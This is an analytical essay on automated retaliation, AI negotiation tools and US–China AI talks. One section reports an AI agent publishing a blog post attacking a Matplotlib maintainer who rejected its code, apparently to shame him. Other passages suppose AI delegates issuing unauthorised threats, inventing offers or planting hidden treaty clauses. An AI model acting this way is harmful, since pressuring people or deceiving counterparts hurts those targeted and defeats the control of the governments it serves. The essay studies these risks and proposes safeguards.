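Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. The Soviet Union approved the development of Perimeter, a system designed to address this problem, in 1974 and deployed it in 1985, according to Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) gives the fullest recent account of the system's role.

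In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre would call political and military leaders together on a secure line. The leaders could then send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even after that, the leaders could decide not to respond, for instance if a single missile seemed to have been launched by accident.

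Perimeter was designed in case the leaders died while they waited. The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's command centre were gone. The post would then fire command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, the missiles would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

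The reserve post of the Soviet Dead Hand system had a human crew. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, described in West Hawaii Today (2012) deep concrete bunkers where a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says there were three officers and that the system checked seismic, light and air-pressure data for signs of an attack.

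Nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom those officers had. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed letting the system fire automatically once the conditions were met, as the nickname "Dead Hand" suggests. Podvig concludes from their documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way, so someone would still have had to assess the situation and decide whether to launch.

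Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in a newspaper interview that it existed and was still on duty. But Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that Perimeter's characteristics are unknown and that most of what circulates about it, including a claim that AI software runs it, is rumour.

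If Podvig is right, Perimeter is a weak precedent for an AI executor. It automated the delivery of an order and some of the checks before it, but the officers in the bunker could have refused to fire. An American president who knew about them could have hoped they would refuse.

The Soviet Union went further in removing people from the system that raised the alarm. In September 1983 its satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, found none and reported a false alarm. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig's account of the procedure suggests war was less likely than that, since the leaders would still have had to agree to act and would normally have waited for explosions. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the satellite system later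 dropped the visual channel that relied on an operator. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas operators had less training and could be swayed by emotion. An operator could still warn his superiors that an alarm looked false, but the system sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically.

### A threat the other side did not know about

Perimeter could not deter the United States while Americans didn't know about it. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had helped perfect the system, told Hoffman that keeping it secret was utter stupidity for this reason. Americans learned about it only in the early 1990s, when Yarynich shared details with the researcher Bruce Blair, who wrote about it in the *New York Times*.

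At least one Soviet official saw the need to tell the adversary about an automated retaliation system. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces an internal document from 1985 in which the head of the Central Committee's military-industry department complained that a proposal for a fully automated system was getting too little attention. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary", as he added in brackets. This was a plan for a commitment in Schelling's sense, but the Soviet Union never carried it out.

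An announcement might not have worked either. When the Soviet Union declared in 1982 that it would not use nuclear weapons first, Western governments were sceptical. A claim about a computer in a bunker would have been at least as hard to check, and American officials had even less reason to trust it.

A secret system could still reassure its owners. A leader who believes that retaliation will happen even if he is killed has less reason to launch in response to a radar signal. Podvig argues that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them", because their plans required only a modest number of missiles to survive. Under the assumptions in one document, about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive and could destroy 80 targets in the United States. That plan depended on the launch order getting through, which Perimeter was meant to ensure. The system may therefore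 have made a hasty launch less likely, even though it deterred nobody.

Russia's best-known public use of Perimeter as a threat came in the summer of 2025, and it doesn't seem to have frightened Trump. He had demanded that Russia end its war against Ukraine within ten days. Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, replied that every new ultimatum was a step towards war. After Trump told him to watch his words, Medvedev wrote that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", as The Wire reported. Trump then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. According to Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025), the Kremlin urged restraint and stressed that Putin alone determines Russia's foreign policy. In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia* (2025), Lavikainen judged that Trump's unexpectedly strong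 reply was useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion.

The exchange between Medvedev and Trump is poor evidence about automated threats in general. Medvedev did not command the Dead Hand, did not claim that anyone had switched it on and set no condition that Trump could meet. Respondents in the British surveys, by contrast, were told in the scenario that the threat was real. This difference may explain why Trump responded with a counter-threat while the respondents showed some willingness to back down, but the respondents also lived in a weaker country and did not have to act on their choice.

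### The flash crash of 2010

Perimeter was a single system designed to respond to an event. The danger of automated systems responding to each other is easier to see in financial markets, where programs have traded at high speed for years. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and traded them back and forth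 among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program sped up, even though few new buyers had appeared. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

Futures stopped falling when an automatic rule at the exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Shares of some companies kept trading for several more minutes at prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades.

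The selling program followed its owner's instructions, and the high-frequency programs followed rules that made sense on an ordinary day. The trouble came from the way the rules reinforced each other, as the rules behind automated tariffs could. Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, later pleaded guilty to bluffing by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which misled other traders and their programs about how many people wanted to sell. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

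States would find it harder to recover than the traders did. The exchange could stop all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards, but no authority has that power over governments, and an airstrike can't be undone. Traders could also switch off their programs and leave the market, as many did that afternoon, while a government under attack can't leave the conflict. States make far fewer moves than trading programs, though, and usually know who they are dealing with, so in most disputes there is time for a phone call. The traders also had no quarrel with each other and made no threats. The crash therefore shows that individually sensible automated rules can interact badly before anyone steps in, but it is little evidence of whether rival governments would let their own systems run that fast.

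Horowitz suggests that governments agree on how to handle accidents with autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. This would help officials explain an accident to each other and keep it from escalating. Unlike the five-second halt, it would require officials to notice the problem and call each other.

### What diplomats and armed forces do with AI

Diplomats already use AI a great deal, mostly for office work. According to *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, December 2025), a paper by a former diplomat for Harvard's Belfer Center, they use it to draft speeches and bilateral agreements, summarise and translate documents, monitor the press, study counterparts' biographies, prepare briefing books and test negotiating arguments. Many are self-taught, and the results depend on their skill and on how flexible their ministry's systems are.

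The named examples of governments using AI are modest. In each, a person decides what to say and AI helps draft or deliver it. In 2023 Nathaniel Fick, then the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting in Spain and found them uncomfortably close in quality to his department's. Kyrgyzstan's prime minister admitted that an AI model had written much of a speech he had just given. In 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson to read out consular statements. Britain's Foreign Office has a tool that drafts replies to routine consular emails, which officers then approve or edit.

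Slunkin describes simulated counterparts, like the avatars McMahon imagined, mainly as a prospect for the next few years. He says diplomats might eventually also have two AI agents negotiate thousands of times to find out which offers work. He imagines a negotiator learning from such a system that mentioning an old treaty while making an offer on oil and prisoners makes a deal 34 per cent more likely.

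A figure like that would be hard to trust, because the ultimate test is whether the real counterpart accepts, and each negotiation happens only once. Agreement between two simulated agents may only show which terms the underlying model tends to accept, and in Touchent's experiment a model's choices changed with the language it reasoned in. Slunkin also wants the State Department to spend more on such tools, so his forecasts emphasise what they could do.

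He mentions a weakness that would affect any adviser built on commercial models. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites a third of the time. A state that can fill the internet with its version of a dispute may therefore influence the briefing a rival's minister reads, without hacking anything. This is a crude form of the noise McMahon expected leaders to generate to confuse models of themselves.

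The Belfer Center has also started a project called MOVE 37 to build AI tools for negotiators. Its director, J. Michael McQuade, called it "a major new project" at a conference in India in February 2026, so results are still to come. According to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), the team plans research agents, source checking, live transcription and translation, displays that track each party's position, and a way to test strategies. McQuade said the aim was to "augment humans" in a fundamentally human process.

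Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, gave the panel an example of where AI would help. When 193 countries negotiated UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, her team had to deal with 55,000 comments, and software could have mapped who held which position. That is mainly a problem of volume, which AI is well suited to. The project's researcher Charlie Posniak described harder problems, including how to represent parties whose strategies change as they interact and how to handle parties that deliberately misrepresent their positions. The second is Fearon's problem of private information, which even accurate sorting doesn't solve because the comments contain only what governments chose to write down.

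Officials may not be ready to judge these tools either. Robyn Scott, whose company Apolitical trains public servants, reported a survey of 5,000 of them in which more than 90 per cent saw great possibilities for AI in government, but only 26 per cent said they understood their country's ethical framework for it. She also said many trial projects had never been systematically evaluated. The survey covered public servants generally, and foreign ministries may do better. But AI advice is especially dangerous when the people using it are enthusiastic and nobody has measured its errors.

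Armed forces have gone further, but in other kinds of work. Singer (2026) writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that all sides used AI in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. American and Israeli forces used it to track their own units and possible targets, and to assign targets for strikes. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran used AI to find and track tankers and helicopters. In a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by China's military, none involved nuclear decisions.

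These systems don't negotiate, but they affect how much time negotiators have. Compellence works by leaving the coerced state a chance to concede between strikes. If software shortens the interval between finding a target and hitting it, a government may have to decide whether to concede while the next strikes are already on their way.

### Whether any government has let AI bargain for it

No government is publicly known to have let an AI system negotiate with another government on its own authority, or commit its country to an agreement or a threat. Slunkin, who wants his government to adopt AI faster, expects negotiation to be the hardest part of diplomacy to automate fully, and says most tools will keep a person involved in decisions. The MOVE 37 team intends to keep human authority central.

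The absence of publicly known cases is only moderately reassuring. A ministry that used an AI delegate in routine talks would have little reason to announce it, and its counterpart might not be able to tell. An official who sends an AI's draft replies unchanged day after day has also handed over the bargaining in practice, but the archive will contain only messages under his name.

Singer gives several reasons to expect leaders to keep nuclear decisions for themselves. Elected politicians would lose office for proposing anything else, and authoritarian rulers don't share power. He adds that armed forces adopt AI to save money, time and staff, and that they don't feel those pressures in nuclear war. If governments do start to delegate, they will probably begin with trade talks, which can involve thousands of tariff lines. Small ministries have few people to check them, and a mistake would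 lose money rather than destroy cities. A deputy minister might let an agent settle the duty on ball bearings, much as Anthropic's employees let agents sell their belongings.

### When a delegate goes beyond its instructions

A government that lets an AI negotiate for it would also be responsible for what the AI does without being asked. AI agents have begun to pressure people outside experiments. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking his motives and character, which Shambaugh took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

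Outsiders can't rule out that someone told the agent to write the post. But if it acted on its own, it attacked the person in its way to achieve a fairly harmless goal, getting its code accepted. An AI delegate told to win a larger fishing quota could similarly threaten to leak a minister's emails, or invent a rival offer, without anyone in its government having thought of it.

The other side could not tell an unauthorised threat from one that the government had ordered and preferred not to admit. Players in Payne's tournament treated accidents as deliberate, and a foreign ministry that received a threat from its neighbour's official system would have good reason to do the same. A government could also exploit the confusion by letting its delegate bluff and blaming the software if the bluff failed. Each time it did, its rivals would have more reason to discount the delegate's promises as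 well as its threats.

Courts have started to decide who is responsible when software misleads a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Treaty law gives governments more protection. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an act by someone without authority to represent a state has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, and ministers would normally sign and ratify whatever a delegate had negotiated.

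The convention also lets a state withdraw its consent to a treaty if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud. A lie by an AI delegate could therefore undo the agreement, even if nobody in its government knew about the lie. To prevent this, officials would have to read everything the delegate had said as well as the final text. If the system exchanges hundreds of messages a day, reading them would take up much of the time it was supposed to save.

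None of these legal rules helps much with threats, because a threat has its effect when the other side hears it. Even if a government disowns the threat the next morning, the other side still knows it might be real.

### What governments have promised

Almost all the promises governments have made about AI and human control concern nuclear weapons. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, the United States was the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to adopt such a policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, it promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year.

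In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, says in the ChinaTalk interview that he wouldn't call this an agreement, though reports often do. He still regards it as a win because China rarely says anything about its nuclear policy. The statement has no provision for checking compliance, and Vaddi notes that checking would require each side to learn how the other is building AI into its forces, which both keep secret.

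US law also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, under Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year. A later Congress can change the law, so it reassures other countries only as far as they trust American politics.

Horowitz names France, China, Britain and the United States as the countries that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, isn't among them, and neither are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. He argues that a government is less likely to take dangerous risks with AI the more confident it is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, which helps explain the pattern. If he is right, the governments most tempted to automate would be those that feel most vulnerable, and they are the least likely to sign a pledge. The Soviet record partly supports him, since fear of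 losing the leadership led to Perimeter, but Soviet leaders declined to make the system fully automatic despite that fear.

Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered giving the decision to a machine. If so, they gave up nothing by making the statement, and by Fearon's reasoning each side can learn little about the other from it. The statement could still be useful as a public standard that makes a later change of policy harder to justify at home and abroad.

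Even in nuclear policy, the pledges leave much open. Chris McGuire, the other former official in the interview, insists that they do not keep AI out of nuclear command systems, where he expects it to be very useful for early warning. The human decision they protect could therefore rest on an AI system's warning of an attack, with no one like Petrov to question it. Vaddi describes a possible future in which a president approves a general plan of attack and autonomous systems already in the region choose when and how to carry out their parts.

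These promises do not cover bargaining or threats of conventional attack, sanctions, cyberattack or export cut-offs. The broadest existing commitment, a 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI that sixty countries have endorsed, deals with armed forces. A government could let software run its trade negotiations, or connect a gas pipeline to an automatic cut-off, without breaking any of these commitments.

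## Arguments on whether AI diplomacy would help or harm agreement on advanced AI

Even friendly governments would find it hard to agree on limits to advanced AI. Each would have to reveal something about its laboratories, believe what the other said about software that outsiders can't easily inspect, and perhaps give up a lead. AI could help by considering more proposals than diplomats have time for and by checking whether each side complies. But the government with the best AI would probably also have the best AI negotiator, and it may need an agreement least.

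### Tools for finding and checking deals

Some researchers who are optimistic about AI diplomacy have sketched AI tools to help groups coordinate. In one design, an AI mediator interviews 3 to 300 people separately, drafts a position they might share, and revises it as they object. In another, each party briefs an AI delegate, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral third system and refer decisions back to the parties. A cheap automated arbitrator could settle later disputes, so that parties would sign deals that now look too risky.

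The most useful tool for an AI treaty would probably be a confidential AI auditor. Two governments would agree on a list of questions. The auditor would read all of one side's records, ask for anything that seemed to be missing and report its answers to both governments. Its operators would then delete the records. A government could learn whether a rival had trained a model above an agreed size without learning how the model works. The researchers consider this one of the harder tools to build, because it would have to be extremely reliable. It also couldn't read the records of a data centre that a government hadn't disclosed, so the other side would still need satellites and spies to look for such sites.

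On balance, these researchers want to speed up some carefully chosen versions of such tools, though they aren't yet sure which. They worry that the same confidentiality would help companies fix prices and plotters organise coups. A coup needs many people to trust each other before any of them dares to speak openly, and a discreet matching service could solve that problem. The researchers hope the rest of society would use the tools to coordinate against such groups. Dafoe and colleagues made a similar argument about cooperative skill. Both arguments have the same weakness, because the plotters might get the tools first. Two leading governments could also use the tools to agree privately on a limit that kept every other country behind.

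Most of these designs need a neutral mediator, a system that all parties trust to hear their private information and propose deals without leaking it. The researchers concede that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies. They hope to build mediators for which lying seldom helps, helps little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to identify. The theorem assumes that bargainers can work out their best lie, which people usually can't do. But this limitation will protect the mediator less as AI improves, because a government with a copy of the mediator could run thousands of practice negotiations to find out which lies work.

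Bargaining over several issues at once and keeping a record of who lied may help more. Governments could negotiate a limit on AI training together with chip exports and tariffs, which would leave more room for trades. A mediator could discount the claims of a party that had misled it before. But governments would negotiate such a limit only a few times, so a lie that worked once might be worth the damage to a government's reputation.

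The evidence so far comes from easier cases. In 2024, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine helped groups of people in Britain with different political views draft shared statements. The participants had little reason to mislead it, but governments would have a lot to gain from doing so. Many AI mediators would also run on models from the same few companies. If a popular model handled one kind of dispute badly, or slightly favoured one side's idea of fairness, every mediator built on it would have the same fault, whereas human mediators don't all make the same mistakes.

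### Giving an AI system the weapons

Some people expect AI to end military competition. They start from Fearon's commitment problem, in which no authority above states can hold them to a deal. They argue that rival governments could create such an authority by jointly handing their weapons to an AI system built to follow fixed rules indefinitely. They point out that the American states gave control of their forces to a federal government, and that members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty. They expect small agreements to grow into larger ones, because parties that trusted the enforcer would prefer a permanent settlement to one that a rival could later challenge.

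Neither the American federation nor the European Union is a close precedent. The American states had just fought a war on the same side when they federated, and about seventy years later eleven states tried to leave and fought the rest. The members of the European Union kept their own armies.

Supporters accept that inspecting an AI system's parameters doesn't reveal how it will behave, and that someone could secretly sabotage a jointly trained system. They reply that governments could train the system together and keep it in joint custody, and need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. But that verification would have to be very good. A government that is wrong about the AI system enforcing the deal loses its means of defending itself, which is far worse than the partial loss of security from miscounting a rival's missiles under an ordinary arms treaty.

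Supporters also argue that as AI raises the stakes, governments will feel more pressure to negotiate. Critics reply that the same stakes could persuade a government to strike while it still can. The supporters' argument holds only if AI's ability to create trust grows faster than the reward for getting ahead, and nobody has shown that it will.

Even a successful deal could be a bad one, because it would reflect how much power each side had when it signed and might last forever. Supporters acknowledge that if the AI systems were loyal to leaders rather than countries, the leaders of the great powers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

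### Using pressure to get a deal

An older framing of the choice starts with a government that learns its rival has a better than 75 per cent chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The government can accept this, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. Acceptance has precedents, such as the United States not attacking the Soviet Union in the late 1940s to stop it getting the atomic bomb. But acceptance would leave the rival to decide alone how safe the system has to be and what to use it for.

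Iran's nuclear programme shows what sabotage and sanctions can achieve. Stuxnet, a computer worm generally attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges but only delayed the programme. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left three years later. On this reasoning, an agreement on advanced AI is the least bad choice, though it's unclear whether the parties could trust each other to keep it. One proposal would copy the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, so that a very large AI training run could start only if both governments approved it.

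Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks pressure can help governments reach a deal of this kind. *Coercive Cooperation* proposes pushing a rival towards an arrangement that benefits it too, but that it resists because of institutional habit, distrust or a failure to see that the arrangement is possible. Drexler imagines AI designing defences and inspections good enough for both sides to be secure without either dominating the other. The table shows his illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

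| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | uncertain, between −100 and 100 for each |

Drexler writes that informed, rational governments with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. Under his payoffs, confidence seems to matter much more than information. If the uncertain outcome when both seek domination is worth 0 on average, A does better by seeking domination whatever B does. A gets 100 rather than 95 if B cooperates, and 0 rather than −100 if B seeks domination. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so learning that cooperation is possible isn't enough to make both governments cooperate.

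Even unreliable inspections can change this. Suppose that half the time they expose a secret bid for domination early enough for the other side to match it, which leaves both with 0 on average. A secret bid against a cooperating rival is then worth 50, well below the 95 from mutual cooperation. A government should still cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below 47 per cent. If inspections work only one time in five, the limit drops to 16 per cent, and at one in twenty it reaches zero. These limits depend on how much governments want to win, which Drexler admits his payoffs may understate. If domination is worth 150 instead of 100, the 47 per cent limit drops to 29.

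Drexler borrows Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat is a promise to do something costly if the other side doesn't comply, while a warning describes what would happen anyway. For example, a government might warn, "If you won't agree to a limit, we will have to keep racing, and that could destroy us both." Drexler thinks this would be more believable and less provocative than a threat, and he's probably right if the government really has no better option.

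His argument about refusals is weaker. He writes that if a rival understands that mutual security is possible and still rejects it, this signals potential hostile intent, and military preparations would be a natural response. But a government might refuse because it doesn't trust the text or the AI that wrote it. If its rival treats that caution as hostility, an offer meant to end the race could speed it up.

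*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), relies more directly on threats. It argues that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The threat would be used to discourage a state from starting such a project (deterrence) or to make it stop one already under way (compellence).

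Such a threat would give a leading state a reason to negotiate with a weaker one. However, AI progress is gradual, and it's much harder to tell when a project has become a bid for dominance than when a nuclear attack has begun. Governments would have to guess where their rivals drew the line, and an AI adviser that misread a routine training run could cause an attack. The threat also gives every government a reason to hide or bury its data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

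### A limit on training runs

Suppose two governments, A and B, negotiate a limit on the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. A's companies are a year ahead of B's, and A's negotiators have the stronger AI. The numbers below are illustrative.

A state that leads in AI gets an advantage in the talks almost automatically, because companies build negotiating agents out of their general models. Studies by Anthropic and by Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models got better terms from weaker ones. The leading state also has more computing power, so it can rehearse more versions of the talks.

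A's AI might help most with definitions. The treaty has to state whether the limit applies to existing models, and whether it covers only the first long training run or also the further training companies do afterwards. A's AI may be able to forecast which wording will favour A in three years. The limit will also influence which state has the better negotiating AI when the treaty comes up for renewal. This is a form of Fearon's commitment problem, because B's bargaining power in the next round depends on the terms it accepts in this one.

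If state A uses an AI to draft a treaty, state B has reason to distrust the text. Suppose a fair treaty is worth 10 to each state. A's AI could instead add a clause whose effect B's reviewers might not understand until later, making the treaty worth 30 to A and −20 to B. If the reviewers catch the clause, the talks end and both states get nothing. If B signs whatever its reviewers approve, A does better on average by planting the clause than by offering the fair treaty whenever the reviewers would miss it more than a third of the time.

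B can do this calculation too. If its reviewers would catch fewer than two thirds of such clauses, it should assume that the treaty contains one and refuse to sign. Both sides then lose the 10 they could have gained, even if A drafted the treaty honestly. A's better AI therefore harms A if B knows about it, so A would gain by helping B check the treaty. But if B doesn't realise how far behind it is, like the Anthropic employees with the weaker agent, it will sign a bad treaty and may leave once it finds out.

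To deter state A from hiding traps in a draft agreement, state B needs an AI good enough to find them, though not necessarily as good as A's. A must also lose something when B catches it. If A can just apologise, delete the clause and carry on, it loses nothing by trying. B could give A more to lose by saying in advance that it will publish any trap it finds.

Agreement also depends on how accurately A reads B. As in the worked example of the two states, an adviser that is only fairly accurate can persuade A to demand too much, and B may then leave the talks. The race and any threats of sabotage would continue.

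If A can keep training larger models during the talks, it gains from every month of delay. A deadline would limit that gain, and a temporary freeze on large runs would limit it more directly. But a deadline gives B less time to check the text. If B's reviewers need a month to find two thirds of the traps and have only a week, B must refuse or sign without knowing what it has agreed to. Deadlines may also make AI delegates more aggressive, as Payne's tournament suggested. A treaty with a fixed final day could tempt both sides to cheat shortly before it, as in Chupilkin's games with a known end. It would be safer for the treaty to continue until one side gives long notice.

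Automatic penalties make cheating less attractive. Suppose a secret training run is worth 20 to a government, inspectors detect it 60 per cent of the time, and the penalty is a loss of 50. If the penalty always follows detection, the expected loss is 30 and cheating leaves the government worse off. If ministers have to approve the penalty and do so only half the time, the expected loss falls to 15 and the government gains by cheating.

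False alarms could lead to wrongful penalties if enforcement were automatic. Suppose two countries each have 20 large data centres, and a monitoring system checks every centre once a month and wrongly reports a breach in 0.5 per cent of checks. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is then 91 per cent. An automatic penalty would probably punish an innocent country within months, and if that country's own software retaliated, the two systems could set each other off, as the trading programs did in 2010. If human inspectors reviewed every alarm before any penalty and caught 95 per cent of the errors, the chance of a wrongful penalty in the first year would fall to 11 per cent.

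The treaty could let an alarm immediately suspend something that is easy to restore, such as chip deliveries, while only ministers could impose lasting penalties or end the treaty. The review also has to finish before a forbidden training run does. Thirty days is short enough if the run takes three months, but if better methods cut that to three weeks, the model will be finished before the review is.

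### Safeguards

Governments could reduce the danger of commitment races with a waiting period. They could agree that an ultimatum becomes binding only a week after its announcement, and that incompatible ultimatums issued in the same week cancel each other. In the commitment game, both sides would then announce a demand for 0.7 every time, both demands would lapse, and each side would get the even split of 0.5, compared with an expected 0.42 without the rule. The week would also let each side see what the other had done before its own ultimatum became binding.

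Nobody could force a government to treat its ultimatum as cancelled, so the rule would work mainly by embarrassing governments that stood firm. It would also need an exception for attacks already under way, and governments would be tempted to describe many other situations as emergencies.

Human ratification is the most familiar safeguard, since parliaments already approve many treaties. It protects a country from a delegate that exceeds its instructions, but it does little against a cleverly worded clause unless the people ratifying the treaty can find the clause themselves. Legislators who relied on the AI that negotiated the treaty would mostly confirm that AI's opinion. Ratification also limits what negotiators can concede, as Schelling described, which could make some talks harder.

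Requiring a minister to approve every threat before a delegate sends it may be more useful. Threats will probably be rare enough for ministers to have time to review them, and a government that received one would know it wasn't a software fault. The rule would still miss some veiled threats, because a delegate that wrote "we would regret any interruption to your gas supply" could say it had only expressed regret.

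Shared tools would address B's distrust more directly. A could give B a program for checking treaty texts, and B could test it by hiding known traps in sample documents and counting how many it found. B would still worry that A had designed the program to overlook certain traps. Two checkers from different developers would help. If each finds half the traps and their misses are independent, together they find 75 per cent, above the two thirds that B needs. If both come from the same underlying model and miss the same traps, they find only 50 per cent, and B should still refuse.

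It is harder to settle who should control the mediator. If a company from A runs it, B has to assume that A will learn the worst terms B would accept. The governments could develop a mediator together, or each could run its own copy on its own computers and accept a proposal only when both copies produce it. Identical copies would show that nobody had tampered with one of them, but not that the original was fair.

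Finally, governments could extend Schwartz and Horowitz's proposed ban on automated nuclear launch to other automatic threats. Banning all automatic penalties would also remove those a treaty might need against cheating. It would make more sense to ban penalties that one side imposes but allow those both sides have formally agreed to, in line with Dafoe and colleagues' preference for commitments that need every party's consent.

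### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons later that year. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

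During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The next round of talks is due by November. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both leaders agreed to use that term, which Trump prefers. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the agreement in *Urgent* (2026) as a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

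Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone", but that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel could still be valuable, because no model in Payne's tournament ever told its rival that a move had been an accident, and a false alarm under a training treaty would need a quick explanation. But if officials have to decide during a crisis what counts as an incident, they may decide too late.

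The US and Chinese governments disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI governance and said the United Nations should have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

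Outside experts also disagree about how much to expect. In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the dialogue could lead to a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous military escalation. The article considers this too ambitious for the next phase. It recommends regular contact between technical experts and argues that the two sides should not trade concessions. That would avoid most of the bargaining problems in the training example, but talks without concessions are unlikely to produce a limit on training.

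The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech on 10 November in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American agenda. He expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other to serious incidents. He did not mention limits on training, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

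Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Both governments thus put economic pressure on each other during talks that involved no AI delegate.

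On 20 November Bessent announced what may be the most important result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also put it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Many smaller decisions, such as intercepting a drone, could fall under the first version but not the second. Xi spoke more generally, calling on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

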